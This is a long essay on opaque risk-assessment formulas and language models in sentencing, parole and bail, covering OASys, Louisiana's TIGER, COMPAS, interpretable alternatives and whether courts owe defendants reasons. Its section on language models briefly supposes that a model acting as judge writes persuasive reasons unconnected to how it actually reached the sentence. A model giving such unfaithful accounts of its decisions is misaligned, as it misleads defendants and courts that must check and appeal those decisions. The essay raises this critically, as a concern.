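# Opaque models in sentencing and judicial decisions: reasons, trust and undetected tampering

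## How statistical models and language models enter sentencing

A risk-assessment instrument uses a questionnaire and a formula to estimate a person's chance of reoffending. Courts, probation services and parole boards use these instruments when deciding on sentences, levels of supervision and early release. Some judges now also use language models such as ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer in text. The two technologies work very differently, but with either one, a judge may sentence someone partly on the basis of a number or a few paragraphs that nobody in the courtroom can explain. For example, a probation officer fills in a form and copies the result into a report, the judge reads the report, and the defendant is told the risk is "medium" or "high". None of them carried out the calculation that produced the rating, so none of them can say why it was not a different one.

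How much a court's decision relies on a model's output strongly affects whether the court can trust that output, what the law requires of the decision, and whether anybody would notice if the output were wrong or someone had altered it.

### Advising, drafting and deciding

A model can advise, draft or decide. A model that advises supplies an estimate or a summary, which an official weighs with other considerations. A model that drafts writes some or all of the decision's text for an official to correct and sign. A model decides when its output is final and no official can overrule it. These roles are less distinct in practice, because a tired official may adopt advice without reviewing it, but the legal position and the place to look for mistakes differ by role.

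In England and Wales, risk scores are advisory. Prison and probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a structured assessment that dates from the early 2000s and contains several reoffending formulas. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, a campaign group's article of April 2025, gives a figure of 9,420 completed assessments for a single week that January and lists bail, sentencing and the type of prison among the decisions that the scores inform. The scores reach the judge through the pre-sentence report, which a probation officer writes. *Probation Service operational implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026* (Poyntz and Callum, 2026), a briefing for Crown Court judges, describes the same arrangement under the new sentencing law, in which the report assesses risk and the court decides. The scores are also used after sentencing.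 According to Clinks, a body that supports charities in criminal justice, a framework due to apply from 1 October 2026 ties the intensity of probation supervision to risk, need and likelihood of reoffending, supported by assessment tools.

Statewatch calls OASys artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) say that it "does not incorporate AI". The disagreement is largely about terminology, but the inspectorate's paper is more accurate about how OASys works. Statewatch describes a system that learns from its inputs and adapts, whereas the formulas in OASys change only when it is revised, which is rare.

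A replacement called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS) is being introduced. In *Administration of Justice*, a Ministry of Justice answer to a parliamentary question, Richards (2025) said that staff in four regions were testing it and that parts would launch nationally from March 2026. The UK Government reported that the sentence-planning part launched nationally in April. Machine-learning tools for the risk assessment are still only a proposal. The ministry's 2025 action plan names them as a possible use. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, that year's Independent Sentencing Review suggested tools that would use data such as behaviour patterns and past compliance to assess whether someone is suitable for a community sentence.

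Probation officers can use a language model to search case notes, and a transcription tool called Justice Transcribe summarised over 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026, according to figures cited by McClory-Tiarks and colleagues. Although these tools don't decide sentences, they can still affect them. If a summary leaves out a remark that would have helped the defendant, the omission may carry over into the pre-sentence report, and the judge has no way of seeing that anything is missing. The same paper raises a similar concern about a proposal for police and prosecutors to summarise case files with AI before the probation officer sees them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, write that language models have also been proposed as decision assistants and even as first-instance decision-makers, which would decide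 a case before any appeal.

Parole in Louisiana is the clearest example of a score that decides the outcome. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the parole committee may release a prisoner only if a validated risk instrument has rated that prisoner low-risk. The state's corrections department and Louisiana State University built the instrument, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), about a decade ago. One of its creators told ProPublica that it was meant to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them extensive counselling, therapy and job training.

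ProPublica's reporting allows a close comparison of two prisoners with the same score and similar records. Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years on drug and gun charges, came before the parole board in 2021 with a moderate score. His warden praised his work in prison. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had been through drug treatment, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary file. Two months before his parole hearing, a letter told him he was no longer eligible for one, because a 2024 change in the law had made the score binding rather than advisory. When ProPublica wrote, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway.

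ProPublica also calls the score the "sole measure" of eligibility, which overstates its role. A moderate score rules out parole, but a prisoner with a low score must still meet the statute's other conditions, including three years without a major disciplinary offence and a hundred hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it. Every member of the panel must then vote in favour. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports both points. It refers to people "not eligible for parole consideration due to their risk assessment score", and it counts 114 grants of parole in 2025 against 277 refusals. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners automatically on this scale. The group affected will shrink, because Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly all crimes committed after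 1 August 2024. For people already in prison, WRKF (2026), a Louisiana public radio station, still listed the low rating among the requirements in January 2026.

### How an instrument is built

The builders start from past cases old enough for the outcome to be known. For each person, they collect facts an official would have had at the time, such as age, criminal record and type of offence, and add a label for whether the person reoffended within the follow-up period. This label is always a stand-in for actual reoffending. In *Revalidation*, the Ministry of Justice's own test of its formulas, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) count someone as having reoffended if they were convicted or formally cautioned for an offence committed within two years, so offences that nobody reported or proved are not counted.

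The builders then use a statistical procedure, often logistic regression, to find the weights that bring the formula's probabilities as close as possible to what actually happened. Weights that fit the old cases well can fail on new ones, so careful builders hold some cases back for testing. LSU's 2021 account of new versions of TIGER, then in development, mentions ten-fold cross-validation. In this method, builders divide the cases into ten parts, fit the weights on nine, test them on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test.

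The result is a probability, but most officials never use it in that form. Someone chooses cut-offs that sort the probabilities into low, medium and high. An estimate that a person has a 48% chance of reoffending is a statistical claim that may be right or wrong, but counting 48% as "medium" is a policy choice that data cannot settle. In Louisiana, a policy of this kind determines who gets a hearing.

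The general reoffending formula in OASys, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale version 3 (OGRS3), is simple. According to Statewatch, the user enters the person's gender, number of previous sanctions, age at first sanction, age at the current conviction and type of offence, and the formula produces two percentages, for reoffending within one year and within two. Its developers fitted it to people from the first three months of 2002. Newer versions exist, but the ministry lacked the resources to put them into use. Other formulas in OASys are just as mechanical, but they also use the officer's own opinion of the person, entered as ratings of matters like "thinking and behaviour" or "temper control".

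### A worked example

An invented formula will do for following a case through. It has a starting value and three weights:

z = −1.5 + 0.2 × (prior convictions) − 0.03 × (age − 30) + 0.5 (if the person misuses drugs)

probability of reoffending = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The first line adds up the points. The second converts the total, which could be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718...). A total of zero gives 50%, a negative total gives less and a positive total gives more. Here, "low" means under 30%, "medium" means at least 30% but under 50%, and "high" means 50% or above.

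A defendant who is 25, has four prior convictions and misuses drugs begins with the starting value of −1.5. The convictions add 0.8, being five years under 30 adds 0.15, and the drug misuse adds 0.5. The total is z = −0.05, which gives a probability of 48.8%. The defendant is rated "medium" by a margin of little more than one percentage point.

One more prior conviction on the form raises z to 0.15 and the probability to 53.7%, which is labelled "high". The formula gives the same result whether that fifth conviction is real, a clerk's error or from somebody else's record. Removing the drug misuse instead lowers the probability to 36.6%. This is a much larger change, but the label stays at "medium", so someone who sees only the label would notice the smaller change and not this one.

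The 48.8% describes a group. If the formula is sound, about 488 of every thousand people with these same facts will reoffend, but no one can tell from the formula whether this defendant will be one of them.

### Ranking people and getting the rate right

Whether a formula is sound can mean two different things, and it can pass on one while failing badly on the other.

One way to judge a risk formula is by how well it ranks people. Suppose a formula scored five people. The three who went on to reoffend had scores of 70%, 50% and 30%, and the two who did not had scores of 40% and 20%. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs, and the reoffender had the higher score in every pair except 30% and 40%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which here is five out of six, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC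 of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The other is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. Of people scored at 20%, about 20% should reoffend. The five scores above average 42%, while three people in five, or 60%, reoffended, so the formula predicted too little. (With five people that could easily be luck. With fifty thousand it could not.)

Halving every score leaves the AUC at 0.83, because the order of the five people does not change. But the average prediction falls to 21%, and the person at 70% drops to 35%, moving from "high" to "medium". Giving all five people a score of 60% makes the average exactly right but lowers the AUC to 0.5, because the formula no longer distinguishes between them. If an agency publishes only an AUC, readers therefore cannot tell whether its percentages are accurate or whether the people in its "high" band belong there.

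Craik and colleagues checked OGRS3's calibration and ranking on 81,258 people who began supervision in the community in the second half of 2018. Within two years 45.07% of them had reoffended, 3.82 percentage points below the roughly 49% that OGRS3 had predicted. For ranking, OGRS3 scored 0.736 on the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC that accounts for people who drop out of the follow-up, for instance because they go back to prison. On the ministry's scale this ranking score is "good" and the calibration is sound. Both ratings are fair for a formula fitted to people from 2002, but a C-index of 0.736 means that in about one comparable pair out of four the formula ranks the wrong person as the higher risk.

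The weaker results come from using a formula outside the conditions that suit it. OGRS3 takes no account of how long someone has already gone without reoffending. When Craik and colleagues applied it to everyone on probation on a given day, many of them well into their supervision, it overpredicted reoffending in the high band by 17.11 points. The formula for sexual offences involving contact was "acceptable" at ranking people, but it predicted too few offences. Its calibration error fell in the worst category on the scale, where the predicted odds are off by a factor of two or more. A court that knew only how well the formula ranked people would not have known about this error.

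### What changes with a language model

The invented formula has four fitted numbers, and a defence lawyer with a calculator can recompute its result during an adjournment. A language model has billions of weights, fitted mainly to predict text rather than reoffending. Its assessment of a defendant therefore has no outcome label behind it, and it has no AUC or calibration figure until someone tests it. Its input is also text, so wording can change its answer. In the formula, four prior convictions add 0.8 to z however counsel describes them. Suttle and Lillis tested whether the decision of a model acting as judge depends on the skill of the advocate. They took fifteen cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, had some models write arguments of varying quality for each side, and had other models decide. For a court, the most important difference is in the output. OGRS3 returns a percentage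 and leaves the officer to comment on it. A language model given the same case file can return a risk level, a proposed sentence and a page of reasons in good judicial prose, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with how it reached the sentence.

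## What makes a model opaque, and whether it has to be

A model is opaque when the people who must rely on its output, or respond to it, cannot follow how the model got from input to output. This can happen for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, if a court orders a company to hand over its code, the model is no longer secret, but this hardly helps the defence if the code contains a billion numbers that nobody can interpret.

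### Four sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the audience's technical illiteracy, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning, which can prevent even an expert with all the code from understanding a model. Courts also have to worry about a fourth form, not knowing which version of the software produced a score.

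Secrecy makes a model opaque to everyone outside the organisation that owns it, including the judge. Disclosure solves this, though a court may order disclosure to a defence expert alone, which helps one defendant but leaves the public uninformed. Owners defend secrecy mainly by arguing that companies need to protect their intellectual property to make development worth paying for, and that people would game a published model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that free models predict recidivism just as well, and that if people can game a system, its designers probably built it badly. Her reply about gaming seems too dismissive for courts, because a defendant who knew the weights could easily give a more favourable answer about how many of his friends take drugs. Gaming is therefore a fair worry about publishing a questionnaire,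 but a weak one about publishing a formula based on age and convictions, which defendants can't manipulate.

A model can be opaque to some people because they lack the expertise to understand it. A statistician can read a logistic formula that most defendants and many lawyers cannot. Training would help, as would publicly funded experts for the defence. The builders can also design the model to require less expertise, for instance by replacing decimal weights with whole-number points that anyone can add up.

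Complexity is harder to address, because it makes the model opaque even to its developers. They can print every number and repeat every multiplication, but they cannot explain in terms a person could follow why one defendant scored higher than another. Neither disclosure nor training solves this. The court can use a simpler model or accept a post hoc explanation, which Rudin argues can never be completely faithful to the original model.

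People who later try to check a score, sometimes including the developer, may not know which version of the model produced it. The agency can easily prevent this by recording the version, settings and date with every score and keeping copies of old versions. But "version" has to cover more than the software. COMPAS, a commercial American instrument, converts raw scores to a scale of 1 to 10 by comparing them with those of a local population, so the same raw score could be a 6 in one county and an 8 in another. In England and Wales, someone who checked an OGRS3 score against one of the newer formulas that the ministry never put into use could get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the officer had made a mistake. If a court uses a language model over the internet, the provider may replace the model without changing the product's name.

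### A secret score, a published table and a public language model

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used risk-assessment instruments in the United States. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its developers based it on an older instrument, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and built it in the 1990s. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns it. After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, including whether their parents have ever been to jail or prison. The core version gives two scores from 1 to 10, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

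COMPAS is probably simpler than its 137 questions make it look. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that the great majority of the questions concern the person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote the formula for the violence score from the company's documentation, and it has five terms. Two are the defendant's current age and age at first arrest, and the score falls as either rises. The other three are subscales for history of violence, history of noncompliance, and vocational and educational problems. Rudin, Wang and Coker count 26 questions behind those subscales. Adding the two ages makes 28 facts, which a patient person could work through on paper.

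That person would also need the weights, and the documentation shows every weight only as the letter "w". It lists the questions that belong to each subscale without explaining how to combine them. Rudin therefore classes COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary, not because it is complicated. If the documentation is accurate, publishing the weights and the scoring key would make COMPAS an interpretable model.

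Outsiders cannot directly check whether the documentation is accurate, but Rudin, Wang and Coker found an indirect way. They looked for people in Broward County, Florida, with no known arrests or other criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible raw scores for their age. If the formula simply multiplies age by a fixed number, as documented, plotting those lowest scores against age should give a straight line. They found a bent line instead, and estimated that ten more years lower the general raw score by 0.56 for a 20-year-old but by only 0.21 for a 55-year-old.

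The evidence for the bend is good but not conclusive. The curve for the general score rests on 100 people, and the researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drugs, so they had to assume that at most ages some people also had the lowest possible scores on those subscales. Two Northpointe representatives published a commentary on the paper, and the researchers replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe could settle the question by publishing the formula. While it remains secret, other researchers and judges can make mistakes. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's well-known analysis of race in COMPAS depended on the straight-line assumption. According to Rudin, the score takes no account of how serious the current offence is, and many judges may not know that.

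The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial instrument, has neither of these problems, because its points fit in a simple published table. Someone who struggles with forms may still need help with it, and a court still has to know which edition the officer used. Publication doesn't make the PSA accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own. The recommendations produced more false alarms, and so were too harsh on cash bail. But because the table is public, a defence lawyer who reads about this can look up the points and argue about them.

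Anyone with suitable hardware can download a language model with public weights, confirm that the file is the right one and run the defendant's case through it as often as they like. This removes the secrecy and, if the court kept a record of the file and settings, the doubt about which version it used. It does very little to make the model easier to understand. The defence can change a word in the case file and see whether the answer changes, which is useful evidence, and researchers can trace some of what happens inside such models. But nobody can read through billions of weights and find the rule that produced "high risk". If COMPAS were disclosed, by contrast, a defence expert could probably recompute and criticise its score over a weekend.

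### Whether accuracy requires complexity

Courts might have to accept complex models if complexity made predictions much more accurate. The experiment in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) did the most to undermine the idea that it does, by comparing COMPAS with people who had no training. The study recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, which gave the person's sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After each prediction, participants learned whether they had been right.

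The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer for each defendant, the participants' accuracy rose to 67%. The participants and COMPAS also ranked defendants by risk about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.70. About 48% of these defendants reoffended, so predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. All three accuracy figures are higher than that, but none is impressive.

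Dressel and Farid also fitted their own formula, which used only age and the number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives its accuracy as 67%. Equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the formula on the same sample, which would inflate its measured accuracy. The objection is reasonable, and a local formula also has an advantage over a national product because it is fitted to data from the county where it is tested. But Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found a similar result when they repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. An ordinary logistic regression on the few facts that participants saw reached 68% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS.

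Lin and colleagues tested the claim about lay people, which held up less well. They suspected that the original design had made the task unusually easy, because real officials deal with untidy files and seldom learn how their predictions turned out. With 645 participants and four sets of cases, they reproduced the original result under the original conditions. For violent reoffending, where only 11% of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS and the logistic regression were both right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the true rate.

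The 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody will reoffend gives the same figure. Ranking people by risk is a better test here. In another set of cases with a low reoffending rate and fuller descriptions, Lin and colleagues had people and formulas pick out the riskier half of the group. The half that the participants chose contained 58% of the eventual reoffenders, little better than chance, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the logistic regression.

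This is a good argument for using a formula instead of unaided judgment, but not for using an opaque formula. The logistic regression that beat the participants and did at least as well as the established instruments is one of the simplest statistical models, and a court could publish it on one page.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin goes further and argues that a model can be simpler still without losing accuracy. Her best-known example is a rule list, a set of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. A program called CORELS found this one in the Broward County data:

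1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of mistake on the Broward County data. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Mathematical shortcuts let the program rule out most of the enormous number of possible lists without trying them, and it found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

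Much of the list's value is that anyone can see its flaws. It predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. It predicts no arrest for a 25-year-old with three prior offences, but arrest for one with four. A lawyer can raise either point with the judge immediately, without an expert or a court order. The lawyer might also object that a yes-or-no prediction is too crude for sentencing.

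Point scores meet that last objection. Rudin gives one for predicting arrest within three years of release. Four facts about prior arrests and youth add a point each, and being 40 or over subtracts one. The totals run from −1, a risk of 11.9%, to 4, a risk of 95.3%. An ordinary logistic formula converts the total to a risk, with z equal to the total minus one, so a total of 1 gives exactly 50%.

She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to her. She bases it mainly on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. She also suspects, but does not claim to have proved, that simple, accurate models should be common. With limited data, many quite different models usually predict almost equally well, and a large and varied enough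 collection of them will probably include one that a person can read. This explanation fits recidivism well, where very different methods keep reaching similar accuracy.

Direct comparisons support Rudin's view on this kind of data. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, found that simple scoring systems matched the most powerful black-box methods on many recidivism problems, although some older methods designed to be readable did worse. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compares models on data from Florida and Kentucky, where several interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes and more accurately than either COMPAS or the PSA. The PSA is itself a simple table, which shows that a readable model can still be a poor one and that finding a good one takes work. Rudin has a professional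 stake in this conclusion, but logistic regressions from two other groups, Dressel and Farid and Lin and colleagues, also support it.

### The case for complex models in bail decisions

The strongest case for complex models comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied several hundred thousand New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, which is far too large for anyone to read in full. It predicted what defendants would do if released, mainly whether they would fail to appear in court, which the researchers count as crime. They then simulated jailing people in order of predicted risk. In these simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jailed population fell by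 up to 41.9% with no more crime.

These gains are large, and the second would affect tens of thousands of people. But the estimates rest on assumptions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone who looked low-risk in the data because of something in the courtroom that was never recorded. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that some judges release many more people than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was on record. The algorithm chose which of these defendants to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compared the crime rate under the algorithm with the rate under that judge.

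This comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants, which is plausible where court schedules allocate the cases. Lenient judges must also be about as good as strict ones at using information only a judge can see, which is harder to check. The gains count as improvements only if judges were trying to prevent the outcome the model predicts. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant has a child at home may be pursuing a different aim rather than predicting badly. In the simulation, the court also follows the ranking, which real judges often won't do.

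The 24.7% figure compares the algorithm with judges, so it doesn't measure what would be lost by using an interpretable model. A short formula would have captured some unknown part of the same gain. Still, Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to care about small differences. If a complex model is right one percentage point more often, it makes 1,000 fewer wrong predictions in every 100,000 cases, a real benefit to weigh against the loss of a score that people can check. For a city with that many cases and good records, it makes sense to build both models and measure the difference.

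### Language models as predictors

Most of these comparisons predate the current language models, and there is little newer evidence. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) includes a test on defendants who came before different judges. The hope was that a language model would add general knowledge to an ordinary table of facts, since its training data probably included a lot of writing about recidivism. Its predictions explained nothing beyond what the other variables already did. The test is weak because none of the facts in the table predicted reoffending well, not even criminal history, but it doesn't support the idea that a language model can get much more out of a few columns of data than a formula can.

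Text is more promising. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses data from a low-security correctional facility where the usual background facts were few and not very informative. A language model extracted measures from the residents' written exchanges, which a two-feature formula cannot use, and these measures helped predict who would reoffend. The older result still looks sound for tables of age and convictions, but it gives little indication of how much a court could learn from the rest of the file.

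### When opacity is a choice

Opacity in a risk score based on a table is often a choice by an agency or a company, and the agency could choose differently. Rudin proposes barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. The milder rule seems hard to object to, because a vendor would need only a few weeks of an analyst's time to comply, and a court would learn how much accuracy, if any, it gained by accepting a score it cannot check.

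Neither rule would do much about a model that reads a case file and writes a judgment. Rudin's worked examples are rule lists, point scores and image classifiers. The fact that three rules can match COMPAS is no reason to expect a readable model that can write a judgment, and whether anyone could build one is an open question. A court could avoid part of the problem by having a language model only extract facts from the file, a person check them against the documents, and a published formula calculate the score. The extraction would still be opaque, and the model might miss something, but every fact that reached the formula would be open to challenge. This arrangement can produce a risk score but not a judgment, because a judgment has to give reasons for the sentence, which a table of points does not contain.

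## What counts as a reason for a sentence

A defendant who asks "why this sentence?" may want to know what caused it (what would have had to be different for the result to change), what justifies it (what counts in its favour), or what motivated the judge (what the judge wanted to achieve). The kind of reason that matters for a judgment is a consideration that someone offers as a justification. People easily mistake the causes that come with risk scores for reasons of this kind.

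### Cause, justification and motive

The invented defendant with the 48.8% score is 25, has four prior convictions and misuses drugs. Suppose a probation officer tells him, "Your score was 48.8% because of your age." This is partly true as a statement about causes. With the same record and drug use, a man of 45 would score 34.3%, and a man of 23 would score 50.2%, which counts as "high".

But his age doesn't justify a heavier sentence. He did nothing wrong by being 25, and many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, so his age can raise his score while also supporting a shorter sentence. His convictions also raise the score, but they are for things he did, and a judge can often treat a bad record as a reason for a heavier sentence. Whether a fact justifies a decision also depends on the decision. Being 25 might be a good reason to offer him a place on a course for young adults.

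*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) gives two examples of systems that can get the right answer without anything that would justify it. An image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Lex Machina, a commercial system, apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. An investor might reasonably bet on those predictions, but no court could tell a company that it lost because of its choice of law firm.

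A judge's motive is also distinct from the reasons that could justify her sentence. Suppose she sends the invented defendant to prison and writes that his four convictions show that community sentences have failed. That reason may justify prison even if she was motivated by an election next month. Volokh (2019), defending AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots*, observes that people would condemn a judge who admitted to choosing a result to please the voters. Whether she has to admit it depends on how much candour judges owe. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, contrasts a narrow duty not to say anything one believes to be false or misleading with a broader duty that also requires disclosing weak points in the argument and, possibly, psychological influences on it. If the judge sincerely believes what she wrote about the convictions, she has probably met the narrow duty but not the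 broader one. A risk formula has no such motive, but the agency that chose its cut-offs may have had motives of its own, such as saving money on prison places.

### What reasons are for

The Supreme Court of Victoria (2017) repeats the Australian judge Michael Kirby's list of the benefits of giving reasons. Reasons let people see whether the decision-maker made an error, and so whether to appeal. They make officials accountable to the people whose rights their decisions affect, discourage arbitrary decisions and encourage careful ones. Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, makes similar claims for reasons that the public can read. Reasons can also guide later cases, and by giving them the court treats the defendant as someone it owes an answer. An accurate model that returned only a sentence could provide some but not all of these benefits.

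Withholding reasons does the most practical harm when there is an error to find. A model that is accurate overall still gets some cases wrong. Suppose the invented defendant's score is too high because a clerk added somebody else's conviction to his file. A judge who writes "you have five previous convictions" gives him the chance to say that he has four. If he is told only that his sentence is three years, he has no stated fact to correct, and running the model again on the same file would produce the same answer.

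An appeal court could still compare a sentence given without reasons with sentences in similar cases and reduce one that was far out of line. It would have much more trouble finding a mistake of law behind a sentence of ordinary length. Even this limited check is rare in the United States. According to the legal scholar O'Hear, most states have no binding sentencing guidelines, and almost all of their appeal courts have avoided correcting outliers.

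Writing reasons also disciplines the writer. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they could not justify a conclusion when they tried to set out the argument for it. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the expectation that writing reasons, and being accountable for them, will make judges think more carefully and keep closer to the law. But careful thought is valuable here mainly because it leads to good decisions. If a model's decisions are already good, little of this benefit is lost when it gives no reasons, although the officials who choose the model and set its cut-offs still need the discipline of giving theirs.

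A model that gives no reasons could still provide some kinds of guidance better than judges do. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can ask Judge.AI for an advisory opinion before they act. Even without reasons, a service like this would let a lawyer enter a set of facts and learn the sentence in advance.

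But each answer would cover only one set of facts. The lawyer might learn that offending while on bail adds three months, but not whether the extra time is for breaking the court's trust or for the danger to the public. She wouldn't know what to expect in a case where only one of these was present. Tasioulas similarly distinguishes noticing a regularity in what officials do from understanding the considerations that guide them.

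A sentence based on a model that gives no reasons doesn't treat the defendant as someone who can understand and argue, however accurate the model is. Sentencing Academy's *Respect and Legitimacy at Sentencing* (2023) starts from Kant's view that people deserve respect because they are rational beings. Tasioulas illustrates a similar idea with a passage from Plato's *Laws*. The doctors who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error and hurry off without explaining anything, while the doctors who treat free citizens discuss the illness with the patient and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. The comparison is loose, because a sentence doesn't require the defendant's agreement, but a court that explains the sentence at least gives him the chance to see its point or argue that it has none.

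Human courts also often give no reasons of their own. *Downright Indifference* (2020) examines one week of decisions by the Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeal court, in cases brought by people without lawyers. In 48 of the 69 decisions (70%), the court only adopted the lower court's reasons or said that it had found no error. *Within the Sound of Silence*, an article about unexplained orders of the US Supreme Court, questions whether giving reasons is always desirable, because it can conflict with other values in the legal process. Both papers make it hard to claim that a decision without reasons is never acceptable. They give weaker support for unexplained sentences, because a sentencing judge has no lower court's reasons to adopt.

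### The argument that human judges are opaque too

Even when judges do write reasons, those reasons may not be what produced the decision. Volokh uses this point to defend AI judges. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can trace how a judge's brain reaches a decision, and often the judge can't either.
2. A judge's written reasons are therefore an account composed afterwards, which may not report what caused the decision.
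3. Courts and the public accept these reasons anyway.
4. A model that reaches a sentence by an untraceable process and supplies persuasive reasons for it is in the same position as the judge.
5. It is inconsistent to reject one decision-maker for a defect that people accept in another.

The conclusion is that opacity is no special objection to a model.

Judges do sometimes decide first and compose their reasons afterwards. Volokh cites research which found that judges' emotional reactions to the people in front of them often influence decisions in ways that the law does not permit. But legal considerations can also change the result, as when a judge looks up the maximum sentence, finds that it is lower than she thought and shortens the sentence she had planned. Tasioulas says that how far judges fall short is a matter for investigation, and that with a human judge it is at least possible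 for the law to really guide the decision. That possibility has some value, but it doesn't help a defendant whose judge decided because of her first reaction to him.

A better reply is that courts accept a judge's reasons mainly as a commitment to a public standard, rather than as a report on her psychology. If she writes that she added three months because the defendant offended while on bail, an appeal court can decide whether bail should count, and a later defendant who was not on bail can argue against getting the extra three months. Both can do this whether or not bail was what moved her.

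This reply has a limit, because a judge who dislikes some defendants can find a different reason each time, and each may look respectable on its own. The cause of a decision therefore still matters, even if nobody can observe it directly.

An appeal court could review a language model's written reasons as easily as it reviews a judge's. Holding the model to those reasons in the next case would be harder, because the court would have to supply them along with the new file, and the model might still not follow them. But a court can test a model in ways it can't test a judge. It can remove the bail offence from the file, run the case again and see whether the sentence falls by three months. Volokh points out that nobody can reliably check a human judge for racial bias by presenting the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race. This test is fairly easy with a program that keeps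 no memory of the earlier run.

If the model fails such a test, however, the court has nobody to hold to the commitment. The court can ask a judge to explain an inconsistency, and she can defend it or change her practice. With a model, the people who run it have to decide which answer was wrong and alter the model, which may change its answers in other cases too. A simple risk formula, by contrast, is perfectly consistent because its weights apply to everyone, but "add 0.15 for being five years under 30" doesn't justify anybody's sentence.

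The argument that human judges are opaque too answers someone who objects to a model only because nobody can see inside it. It doesn't show that a model's reasons serve the same purpose as a judge's, because a judge can adopt a standard as her own, while the people running a model have to adopt one on its behalf.

### An oracle whose sentences are always right

Suppose an oracle always gave the right sentence but never explained it. There would be no errors to expose and no need for appeals. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Afrouzi, 2024) considers a similar case, a system that accurately predicts how a good human judge would decide. Afrouzi objects that the system would still base its predictions on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not on the considerations that make the judge's decision a good one.

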